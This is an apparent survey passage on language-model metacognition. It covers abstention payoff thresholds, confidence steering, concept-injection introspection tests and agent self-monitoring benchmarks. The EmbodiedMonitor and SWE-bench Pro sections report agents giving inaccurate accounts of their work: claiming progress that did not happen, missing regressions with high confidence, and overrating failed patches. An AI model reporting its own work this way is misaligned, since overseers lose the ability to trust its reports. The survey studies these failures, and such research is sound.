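The scoring makes this result harder to interpret. Asking guarantees a net half point if the teammate is truthful, while passing earns a full point if the contents haven't changed. A model that thinks they probably haven't changed should pass, even if it knows it can't be sure. But a second test suggests that the scoring doesn't fully explain the result. When Ackerman asked six models simple questions about who knew what, they were right 95% of the time about the teammate and 61.5% about themselves. Even so, the task differs from the Delegate Game, because anyone who reads the story can work out what the character knows. It tests whether a model can follow its own position in a story, and a model could do well without sensing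 how confident it is.

*Nudgeability* (2026) studies models that reason before deciding whether to hand a question to a tool. It interrupts their reasoning to insert a first-person sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The models followed these signals without tracking their own competence. A neutral control sentence typically made little difference, but with Qwen3-32B on one set of questions it lowered delegation by 31.4 percentage points, more than the confident sentence did. A single sentence in a model's reasoning can thus change whether it delegates, so a rerun of the Delegate Game on reasoning models would need to separate the effect of what they had just written from the effect of what they knew.

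## Choosing whether to answer or abstain

In the Delegate Game, a model's choice depended on its opinion of its teammate as well as its confidence in itself. An experimenter can remove the teammate and offer a fixed score for abstaining instead. The model should then answer only when its confidence is above a threshold that the experimenter can calculate from the payoffs.

### The payoff threshold

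Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 3, and abstaining scores 0. If the player's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

points. This is more than 0 when p is above 0.75, so a player who wants the highest expected score answers only when it is more than 75% confident. In general, if a right answer earns g, a wrong one costs l and abstaining earns s, the player should answer when

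p > (s + l) / (g + l)

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| +1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| +1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |
| +3 | −1 | +1 | 50% |

The last row comes from *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities. The guaranteed point for skipping raises the threshold for answering from 25% to 50%.

A single choice shows only whether the player's confidence is above or below the threshold. The experimenter can narrow the range by asking the same question in separate conversations with different penalties for a mistake. A player that answers when the penalty is 3 but abstains when it is 9 is between 75% and 90% confident.

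Letting the player choose the size of its bet is often no more informative. In another part of *MIRROR*, the model bets 1 to 10 points on its answer, and wins or loses that amount. If the answer has probability p of being correct, a bet of b points earns b(2p − 1) on average, so the best bet is 10 when p is above 50% and 1 when it is below. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) also used even odds, with bets of 1 to 100,000 coins in a fictional prediction market. Larger bets may still go with higher confidence, so an experimenter can use them to rank answers, but can't convert them into probabilities. The Brier score avoids this problem because a player gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence.

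### What the threshold assumes

zxsimon prefers bets to self-reports because a model may state a well-calibrated number and then ignore it when it acts. But deriving confidence from a bet requires the player to be rational, risk-neutral and trying to maximise its expected score. A risk-neutral player cares only about the average result, so it is indifferent between a sure 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 3 points.

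If a player weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, it treats the penalty of 3 as 6, which raises its threshold from 75% to 86%. It will abstain when it is 80% confident, and an experimenter who assumes risk neutrality will conclude that it was less than 75% confident. If a model misunderstands or ignores the payoffs and answers everything, it will appear confident in every answer. An experimenter therefore can't tell an unsure player from a cautious one by counting abstentions. The questions a player skips are better evidence, because a cautious player should still abstain mostly on those it is least sure of.

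A player can also follow the threshold perfectly and still lose points through a failure of monitoring rather than control. If it is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

The DeepMind and Kaggle contest also had a metacognition track, which zxsimon and a partner entered without winning. One of the contest's four grand prizes of $25,000 went to GAUGE, by Eros GenAI, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. That opinion piece describes GAUGE only as a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, so it is unclear whether models express that uncertainty by betting, abstaining or stating a number.

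### Measuring confidence before offering the choice

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues measured each model's confidence before giving it the option to abstain, then estimated its threshold for abstaining from its choices instead of assuming one. The four-phase experiment used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and one model each from DeepSeek and Qwen. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time, so their conclusions apply to models that abstain reasonably often.

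In Phase 1, the models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each with four options. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers rescaled them to match the model's accuracy on 1,000 other questions.

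In Phase 2, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt said "It's better to be safe than sorry" and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues modelled these choices with a logistic regression:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

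Confidence is the Phase 1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1. Difficulty is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, with the options in a different order each time. With confidence as the only predictor of GPT-4o's abstention, the coefficient on confidence (β_C) was −4.87, so when the chance of abstaining was near 50%, a rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered it by about 12 percentage points.

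They also tested other predictors that might explain abstention without any self-evaluation, including how closely Wikipedia search results matched the question and a numerical summary of the question's content and structure. Confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for the content summary and 0.005 for the search match, where 0 means a fit no better than assuming a constant abstention rate. With all the predictors in one model, a change of one standard deviation in confidence had about ten times the effect of the same change in any other predictor. However, the control for surface cues is incomplete, because the content summary captured only 23% of the variation in the data it summarised.

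The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the expression inside σ is zero. Kumaran and colleagues estimate this threshold at about 77% confidence for GPT-4o. But the coefficients they report for the version that uses only confidence give 2.746/4.871, or 56%, so the exact threshold is uncertain. GPT-4o also often answered below the threshold and abstained above it.

Abstaining reduced GPT-4o's wrong answers from 36.3% of questions in Phase 1 to 13.4%, but it also removed many right answers. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore only a little higher, at 69.1% compared with 63.7% on all questions in Phase 1. If its underlying answers stayed the same between the phases, it abstained on about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. With +1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, it would have scored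 −102, much better than −452 in Phase 1 but worse than the 0 it would have scored by always abstaining.

### Steering confidence

The first two phases showed that confidence and abstention were related, but not that one caused the other. For example, training might have taught a model to decline questions about obscure people, and obscurity would also lower its confidence. Abstention would then go with low confidence even if the model never used its confidence to decide. Changing the model's confidence without changing the question can separate these explanations, because the person stays just as obscure.

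In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues did this by steering Gemma 3 27B. They started with questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it had the option to abstain. For each, they calculated a margin, the probability of the best real option minus the probability of abstaining. They took the steering direction from 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one, and steered Gemma both ways along it while it answered 500 other questions.

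Without steering, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Because the two directions had opposite effects, steering probably did more than disrupt the model. Gemma answered 59.5 more questions in every hundred at the high-confidence extreme than at the low-confidence extreme. It got only about half of these additional questions right, compared with 59.2% of the questions it answered at the low-confidence extreme.

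Steering could have reduced abstention by raising Gemma's confidence or by making it more willing to answer at a given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues separated the two with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate variable. In total, each unit of steering towards high confidence lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82, which multiplies the odds by 0.44. Each unit also shifted probability from abstaining to the real options by 0.11, and the coefficient linking that shift to the log-odds of abstaining was −5.15. The product of the unrounded values is −0.55, or 67.1% of the total effect. A change in willingness to answer accounted for another 26.2%. Controlling for difficulty raised the share that passed through the shift in probability to 71.0%.

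The mediation result is weaker evidence than it appears from these percentages. Gemma always gives its most probable response, so it abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than every real option. The "confidence shift" in the analysis is the change in the gap between the probability of abstaining and that of the most probable real option, so it is close to a restatement of the choice it is supposed to explain.

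The steering direction has a similar problem, in that it may partly represent a tendency to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues built it using only questions that Gemma had answered, so they did not directly contrast answering with abstaining. But the low-confidence questions had a higher average probability of abstention than the high-confidence questions (0.27 compared with 0.12). They used activations from Phase 2 because steering usually works best in the context the activations came from. Using a direction from Phase 1, when Gemma had no option to abstain, would be a cleaner test.

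### Telling the model when to abstain

In Phase 4, the prompt stated a confidence threshold, T%, with T ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The model had to rate its confidence silently from 0 to 100, answer if the rating was above T, and otherwise choose a fifth option, which was to ask an all-knowing "oracle" model for advice. The model didn't have to work out the threshold from payoffs, so misunderstanding the payoffs could not affect the result.

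GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and its Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions it would answer. Threshold and confidence had similar standardised effects, 1.03 and 1.09. But GPT-4o was far more cautious than its instructions required. According to the fitted model, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with confidence in per cent. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. At a threshold of 50%, it needed about 82% confidence to be as likely to answer as to abstain. A player that followed the instruction exactly would have a slope of 1 and a constant of 0. The slope was 1.49 for the Qwen model, 1.05 for DeepSeek's and 0.66 for Gemma.

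Accuracy on the questions GPT-4o answered rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for each 10-point rise in T. The offer of advice could also explain some of the model's caution. The prompt set no penalty for asking the oracle, so a model could improve its chance of a correct final answer by asking more often than its instructions allowed.

With the original prompt, Gemma hardly responded to the threshold, abstaining less than 5% of the time until it reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues therefore tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one with which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. Because they chose a prompt that makes Gemma respond to the threshold, the result doesn't show that Gemma would do so with ordinary wording. But this choice doesn't explain why abstention also depended on Gemma's confidence in Phase 1.

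### Stated confidence as a separate predictor

After Phase 1, each model also saw the question again with its own answer and rated how likely that answer was to be correct, using ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the probabilities did, and correlated only moderately with them (about 0.3 to 0.4). Yet for all four models, a regression that included both measures predicted abstention better than one that included either alone.

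This bears on the objection that a model in the Delegate Game may pass only because no answer is strong enough to beat the option to pass. If abstention depended only on how the answers compared with that option, and the Phase 1 probabilities fully measured this, a rating from a separate conversation wouldn't improve the prediction. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model also evaluates its answer in a way its answer probabilities don't fully capture. However, two noisy measurements of a single kind of confidence could also each improve the prediction, since each would correct some of the other's errors. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their results alone don't establish a second level of evaluation.

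A simple linear predictor using Gemma's activations just before it answered in Phase 1 explained 58% of the variation in the probability measure and 39% of the variation in the ratings. It explained almost none of either from activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, so this confidence seems to come from processing the options rather than from the topic alone. The activations were a poor guide to whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of at most 0.59, and contained no further information about correctness that helped predict abstention. Gemma's abstentions therefore seem to reflect low confidence rather than hidden information that its answer was wrong.

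### From facts to longer work

The warning in the Phase 2 prompt makes abstention ambiguous. A model might choose the fifth option because it doesn't know the answer, or because it has concluded that none of the four is correct. In both cases, the model would have low confidence in the best option, so the regression can't separate them. Phase 4 removed the warning, but the steering experiment used the Phase 2 prompt. Explicit payoffs would give the model a reason to abstain without suggesting that a question has no answer.

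The models were not reasoning models and had to reply with a single number, so Kumaran and colleagues could measure and steer their confidence at one point, just before the answer. A reasoning model's confidence may change many times before it replies, and they leave open whether steering would work in that case. An agent also rarely chooses among four options that include the right answer. It may have to decide whether to run another check, ask the user or abandon its plan, and the consequences of a mistake may not be clear until later.

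## Detecting interference with a model's internal states

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's confidence and looked at how its choices changed, but did not ask the model whether it had noticed anything. Other researchers do ask, in experiments that resemble planting an error, except that the experimenter alters the model's internal state instead of the text it reads. Some models can report such changes. Researchers disagree about whether this shows introspection, the ability to detect and report one's own internal states.

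### Injecting a concept

A language model computes its activations in layers, often several dozen, with thousands of numbers for every token at each layer. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations after the same request about other words. He then steered the model with the result during a different task:

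h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for a token at one layer, v is the pattern for the concept, and α is the strength of the injection. The text stays the same.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their minds and would do so on some trials. He then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. A second model judged the replies. Lindsey counted a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before using the word for that concept. The last requirement excluded cases where the model could have inferred the injection from its own output. In one trial where the injected concept was "amphitheaters", the model denied any injection, wrote the word in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported that something was odd.

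At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones could overwhelm it, as when "dust" led it to describe a speck of dust. Sometimes it denied an injection that was plainly affecting it. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote that it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

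Some misses may reflect a reluctance to claim internal states. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that is associated with refusing requests. The model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The version of Gemma without assistant training reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also found that some of the trained model's internal features respond to the unusual pattern an injection creates and suppress other features that would produce a default "no". Largely separate mechanisms in later layers identify the injected concept.

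An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions. But in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) consider the yes/no test confounded in small open models. Their control questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, are ones where the answer is obviously "no".

Asking where the injection occurred avoids this problem. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the token's label, or answer "none" if nothing was injected. Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, Gemma-3-12B located 66% of injections, Qwen3-4B 54% and Llama-3.1-8B 44%. Guessing among the ten would locate 10%. The rates would probably be lower for concepts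 in general, because the study used only the 300 concepts that were easiest to locate in earlier trials. Models did worse than chance when the injection was a random pattern of the same size, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain their success with concepts.

Lindsey also showed that an injection can change how a model judges its own output. He forced a random word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for that word into Claude's activations before the word, Claude was more likely to accept it as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word had no similar effect. Claude's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text of the conversation.

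### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such results don't establish introspection in a strong sense, which must meet two conditions.

The first is privileged access, which for Singh and colleagues means that a report must depend on internal states beyond what the input provides. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that didn't require such access. A model wrote a sentence and then estimated its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. After writing a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Another model could make the same estimate by reading the sentence.

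The second condition is second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. This rule could detect interference reliably without representing the activations as its own state, so accurate reports aren't enough to show that a model meets this condition.

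### Injection or suggestion

Concept injection meets the privileged-access requirement because the text is the same with and without the injection. But in Lindsey's trials, a model that could only tell that something was unusual would give the same yes/no answers as one that recognised interference with its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials without injection, in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and must bring it into every reply.

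At first, the model could only answer that there had been an injection or that there had not. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 11% of the trials that had one, and on 49% of the trials where the prompt only suggested the concept. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 36% and 33%. The limited choice of answers contributed to these mistakes, since the model could not report that the prompt was responsible.

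Singh and colleagues then added a third answer option, that the experimenter had manipulated the prompt. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers for one of the two wordings they tried.

| What the experimenter did | Model reports nothing | Model reports an injection | Model reports a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Suggested a concept in the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

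After a real injection, the model identified the prompt as the cause almost as often as the injection. But it reported injections more than twice as often after real injections as after suggestions, and it missed most of the suggestions. A general sense that something is unusual doesn't fully explain this pattern. With the other wording, the model performed near chance and mostly reported injections.

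Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations. Their open models may also detect injections differently from Claude. Llama-3.1-70B did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through its layers. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) also found that models detected only injections made in early layers. They attribute detection to general-purpose attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, rather than to a special circuit for introspection.

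Models that also process images make a similar mistake about where a concept came from. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, showed Gemma 3 27B a plain grey image and injected a concept. The model correctly reported the concept as an injected thought in 35% of trials. When they asked only for the first word that came to mind, the same injection produced the concept in 3%. When the image showed some other object, correct reports fell to 3%. With the grey image and twice the injection strength, the model reported seeing the concept in 51% of trials. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures, for example "temptation" when shown an apple.

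Confusion about the source of a thought doesn't rule out introspection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine monitor could register what a thought is about without knowing where it came from. Even perfect scores on their test wouldn't prove second-order computation, because a model could learn to recognise injections by some telltale sign.

Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. In their view, a report is introspective if it depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on the model's written output, and is more than a direct translation of the change into words. They identified two groups of attention heads. One influences whether the model reports a change, and the other helps select the position it names. Resetting the first group to its normal values suppressed reports even when the second still had information about the position.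 This shows that the model has an organised mechanism for reporting changes, but it could still work like the simple rule that responds to large activations.

### Predicting labels from the model's own activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it, and did not alter anything inside the model. They used sentences describing moral and immoral behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her.

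Researchers averaged the model's activations over the tokens of each sentence and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They labeled the sentence 1 if this value was high and 0 if it was low. The model then read a series of labeled sentences and predicted the label of a new one, without being told what the labels measured.

One direction came from a classifier that separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, ordered from most variation to least. Llama-3.1-8B predicted better with more examples, and it did best on the morality direction and better on early components than later ones. Its accuracy stayed well below that of an ideal observer of the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

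But a reader who noticed that the kind sentences all had the same label could continue the pattern without access to activations. Singh and colleagues tested this with two controls. In one, they shuffled the morality labels before training the classifier. The resulting direction still gave every sentence a definite label, but the label was unrelated to the sentence's meaning. The model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. In the other, they trained simple classifiers to predict the principal-component labels using only the representations of the words before the model's first layer. With the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or beat the model.

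The input-only classifiers are stronger evidence than the test with a shuffled direction. A shuffled direction may account for little of the variation in the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found such directions harder to predict, so even a model with limited privileged access might fail that test. The classifiers show that the original task doesn't require privileged access, but they don't show that the model solved it the same way.

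Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment from *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). Models read claims, such as "the capital of France is Rome", that contradicted facts they had learned. They then predicted labels for how strongly their activations had represented each answer. Gemma 3 27B predicted the label correctly 48% of the time for the true answer and 42% for the false one. Classifiers given only the initial representations of "France" and "Rome" scored 57% and 50%.

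Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also altered the activations without changing the text, and the model's predictions shifted, which shows that the activations influence the predictions. But Singh and colleagues point out that any calculation using the altered activations would also shift, whether or not it involves introspection.

### Raising a hidden score

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations along a direction when asked to imitate one of the labels. A model could do this by writing a kind sentence, so Aoki and colleagues instead made the model repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a classifier scored the model's activations from 0 to 100, for instance on how positive they were. The model received this score and had to raise it without knowing what it measured.

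Aoki and colleagues compared scores that rewarded positive activations with scores that rewarded negative ones, and used random scores as a control. They tested four Llama and Qwen models on sentences about sentiment, morality and factual truth. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the result differed significantly in the expected direction, far more than chance would produce. But the effects were all small, and more than half came from the sentiment sentences. In the sentiment results they plot, the activations became more positive under all three kinds of score.

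Even these small effects may not reflect control. If a sentence's activations become more positive for reasons other than control, scores that reward positivity will rise, and reading a series of high scores might itself make the activations more positive. The results give little support to the claim that models can control their activations. Aoki and colleagues note that the results don't rule out this ability either, since a model could have it and still fail their task, although success would be evidence of it.

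### Predicting one's own behaviour

The clearest claim of privileged access in recent models comes from Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*. They define introspection as having accurate beliefs about one's own policy, meaning how one responds to any given input. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, which models do without written reasoning:

- Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the reply the model would give to a prompt.
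- Predict which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning about it.
- Identify which of five similar questions produced one of the model's answers.
- Write ten indirect clues from which a fresh copy of the model can guess a secret word.

Naphade and colleagues found that, on average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). On the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer than its immediate answers to the choices it made after reasoning, so it seems to have had some information about where its reasoning would lead.

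Predicting a model's behavior better than other models do does not establish that the model has privileged access to itself, as Singh and colleagues define it. The other models may do worse only because they respond differently, and a closer imitation of the model might predict it just as well. The clue task adds little evidence, because nearly every model scored above 90%.

A model could also predict the third word of its reply by starting to compute the reply it would usually give and reading off that word. Singh and colleagues accept that such self-simulation can involve privileged access, but they don't count it as second-order computation, because the model doesn't need to represent its own processing. Naphade and colleagues leave introspection about activations to future work, so their results don't contradict the experiments that cast doubt on that kind of introspection.

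### What self-correction requires

The two sides disagree partly because they use different definitions. Singh and colleagues require a dedicated capacity for a model to inspect its own hidden states, beyond the ordinary computation that produces an answer. Lindsey requires a model's report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state it describes, and not to come from the model reading its own output. He also requires an internal representation of the state, but concedes that his evidence for this is indirect. Naphade and colleagues require only accurate predictions of behaviour.

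An agent can correct itself without meeting the strong definition. Suppose the flight agent books the wrong day, and unusual activations trigger a simple alarm. If the agent then rereads the request and fixes the date, the customer gets the right flight whether or not the alarm involved a second-order representation.

Self-correction doesn't always need privileged access. An agent that booked the wrong date, for example, could find the error by comparing the booking with the request. Privileged access matters more when the written work contains no sign of the error. A price that the agent guessed can appear identical to one that it looked up, and the only evidence of the difference may be in its activations.

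Singh and colleagues suggest that evidence of a representation about the model's own processing would be stronger if the representation responded to different kinds of abnormality and later processing used it to adjust confidence or change course. A self-correction task could test both by varying the fault and recording whether the agent checks its work. Most injection experiments end with the model's report, so they don't show whether a model that can name an injected concept would also recheck a doubtful refund.

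The right repair can still depend on the source of the problem. If a wrong price came from a misleading web page, the agent should stop trusting that page, but if the agent guessed the price, it should look it up. An agent that confuses the two may notice the error but repair it the wrong way. Several of these models showed a similar confusion when they mistook suggestions for injections or the reverse.

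## Reporting on progress during a long task

An experimenter can interfere with a model's environment instead of altering its activations. Suppose a simulated robot drops the key it is carrying and no message reports the accident. If the robot relies on its record of commands, it will report that it is still holding the key, even though it could see the key on the floor if it looked. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of household tasks with such accidents. At every step, the agent reports how far it has got, whether its last action helped and how the task will end, and the simulator's records show whether each report is true.

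### Four kinds of report

The benchmark has 41,321 tasks in 39 simulated indoor scenes. The easiest tasks require a single bodily action, such as waving, while the hardest combine several goals, such as eating some bread and then reading for two seconds with the lights on. In each round, the model receives a first-person image, a text description of its own state and the objects in view, and a history of its actions and earlier reports. It then writes its new reports and either chooses one of 42 actions or stops. It has two or three rounds for the easiest tasks and 15 for the hardest.

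The reports are of four kinds:

- **Final-outcome forecast:** which of the task's requirements the agent will have met by the end. It makes this forecast before starting and revises it as it works.
- **Current progress:** which requirements it has met so far.
- **Process change:** whether the last step brought progress, no change or regression.
- **Retrospective assessment:** which requirements it met, judged after it has stopped.

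The agent attaches a confidence to each report. When the report is a list of requirements, the confidence is the probability that the whole list is right, so one omission makes the report wrong.

A program scores the process-change reports by breaking each task into conditions. In the task "put the key on the table", the requirement is that the key is on the table, and holding the key is a prerequisite. Picking up the key meets a condition, so it counts as progress. Looking around the room meets none, so it counts as no change. If the key falls before the agent reaches the table, the agent no longer meets the prerequisite, which counts as a regression. Once the key is on the table, the program stops checking whether the agent is holding it, so letting go doesn't count as a regression.

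### Silent perturbations

Yang and colleagues programmed 17 perturbations that block or undo the effect of an action:

| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive action | 7 | The agent tries to open a door, but the door doesn't move |
| Incomplete execution | 3 | The agent stops walking before it reaches its destination |
| Displaced object | 2 | Rubbish lands beside the bin |
| Lost readiness | 3 | The agent lets go of a tool before using it |
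| Lost proximity | 1 | The agent ends up too far away to carry out the next operation |
| Reversed lighting | 1 | The lights come back on when the agent tries to lie down |

Whenever a perturbation could apply, the simulator triggers one with 80% probability, up to two per run on the easier tasks and three on the harder ones. It never disturbs the same condition twice, so the agent can still finish. The agent gets no error message, but the next image and object records usually show what happened. A few perturbations are hard to see, such as a door that fails to close when only part of it is in view, so a missed perturbation isn't always a model error.

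About half the runs in the experiment had no perturbation, and the main results combine disturbed and undisturbed runs, so they don't show how much worse a model's reports become when something goes wrong unannounced. *SCOPER* (2026), a similar benchmark, controls for this by allowing each failure to be switched off, which creates a twin task that is otherwise the same. It also gives the agent even less help, because the response to an action states only that the call has finished, even if the system rejected it.

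### False progress and missed regressions

Yang and colleagues ran eight models from late 2026 on 100 of the tasks. The models included three GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models that did the housework better generally also reported on it more accurately. Terra beat Sol on both, and Haiku beat Sonnet, although Sol and Sonnet are nominally the stronger models.

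Part of this association is automatic for forecasts, because a model that always predicts complete success, meaning that the agent will meet every requirement, is right exactly as often as it succeeds. Most of these models' forecasts predicted complete success. Models kept the same forecast from one round to the next 87.5% of the time, and 90.9% of those unchanged forecasts predicted complete success.

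Models overestimated their progress more as they worked, and in the last third of a run their estimates were 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points too high. Early in a run, a model can usually be right by reporting that it has done nothing yet. Later it has to check which actions worked and whether earlier achievements still hold. Seven of the eight models became less confident in their progress reports over time, but their confidence fell less than their accuracy. Gemini's confidence stayed between 96.2% and 96.9%.

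The models were fairly good at recognising real progress, but they also reported it when nothing had changed. In one run, the agent had to wash its face and then eat bread. It picked up an eggplant, ate it, and reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress, explaining, "I infer bread was consumed." Mistakes about the object made up 71.3% of Luna's false progress reports. Terra more often acted on a relevant object but failed to meet the task's conditions. Other false reports counted a search as progress, or claimed credit for a condition that already held. (GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, sorted the errors into these types.)

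The models also missed regressions, which an agent has to notice before it can correct them. After a perturbation made one agent drop its bread, it saw its empty hand and concluded that it had eaten, although its hunger level had not changed and the bread was visible on the floor. In another run, a DeepSeek model picked up a mop and correctly reported progress. When a perturbation made it drop the mop, it noted that the mopping had failed but reported "no change" with 99% confidence.

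A false report can also distort the forecast. When the forecast did not change, confidence rose after both true and false progress reports, though less after false ones. When a false progress report coincided with a revised forecast, predicted completion rose by 30.6 points on average and forecast accuracy fell by 27.3 points. The agent's earlier reports stay in its history, so a mistaken belief that it has eaten the bread may also influence later rounds.

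The models' confidence still gave some indication of which reports were right. For current-progress reports, the AUROC within a single run was above 0.79 for six of the eight models. But the step number alone could account for some of this result, because accuracy and confidence both tended to fall late in a run. A rule that lowered confidence at each step would also separate many right reports from wrong ones.

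*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* shows how well such a rule can work. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output forecast success on recorded runs with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 in three text environments. In two of them, it did better than the stated confidence of a model trained to forecast its own success. Comparing reports made at the same step removes this advantage.

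### Coding agents that forecast success

The household agents could see most of the results of their actions, but reading a program often doesn't show whether it will work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied forecasts on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs and additions to existing software. One agent wrote each patch, and separate agents running on the same model estimated the patch's chance of success. The assessors could read files but not run code or tests.

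Before the coding agent started, an assessor saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, assessors saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's steps. Afterwards, an assessor saw the finished patch and was asked either to judge whether it was correct or to look for bugs before judging it. The table shows the average estimates and the actual success rates.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
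|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro's agents succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but its assessors predicted 77% after an ordinary review of the patches. All three models lowered their estimates during the work, but Kaddour and colleagues found that the estimates fell about as much on tasks the agent went on to solve as on tasks it failed. The decline therefore doesn't show a growing awareness of trouble. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points on successes and 38 on failures, a weak relationship with the outcome in the wrong direction.

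The estimates then rose again once the patch was finished, from 17% to 61% for Claude. Assessors during the work saw the agent's struggles, while the final reviewer saw only the result. One task required adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, an assessor gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in another program. The reviewer gave 82% after reading the patch, which looked plausible but failed.

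### Calibration without discrimination

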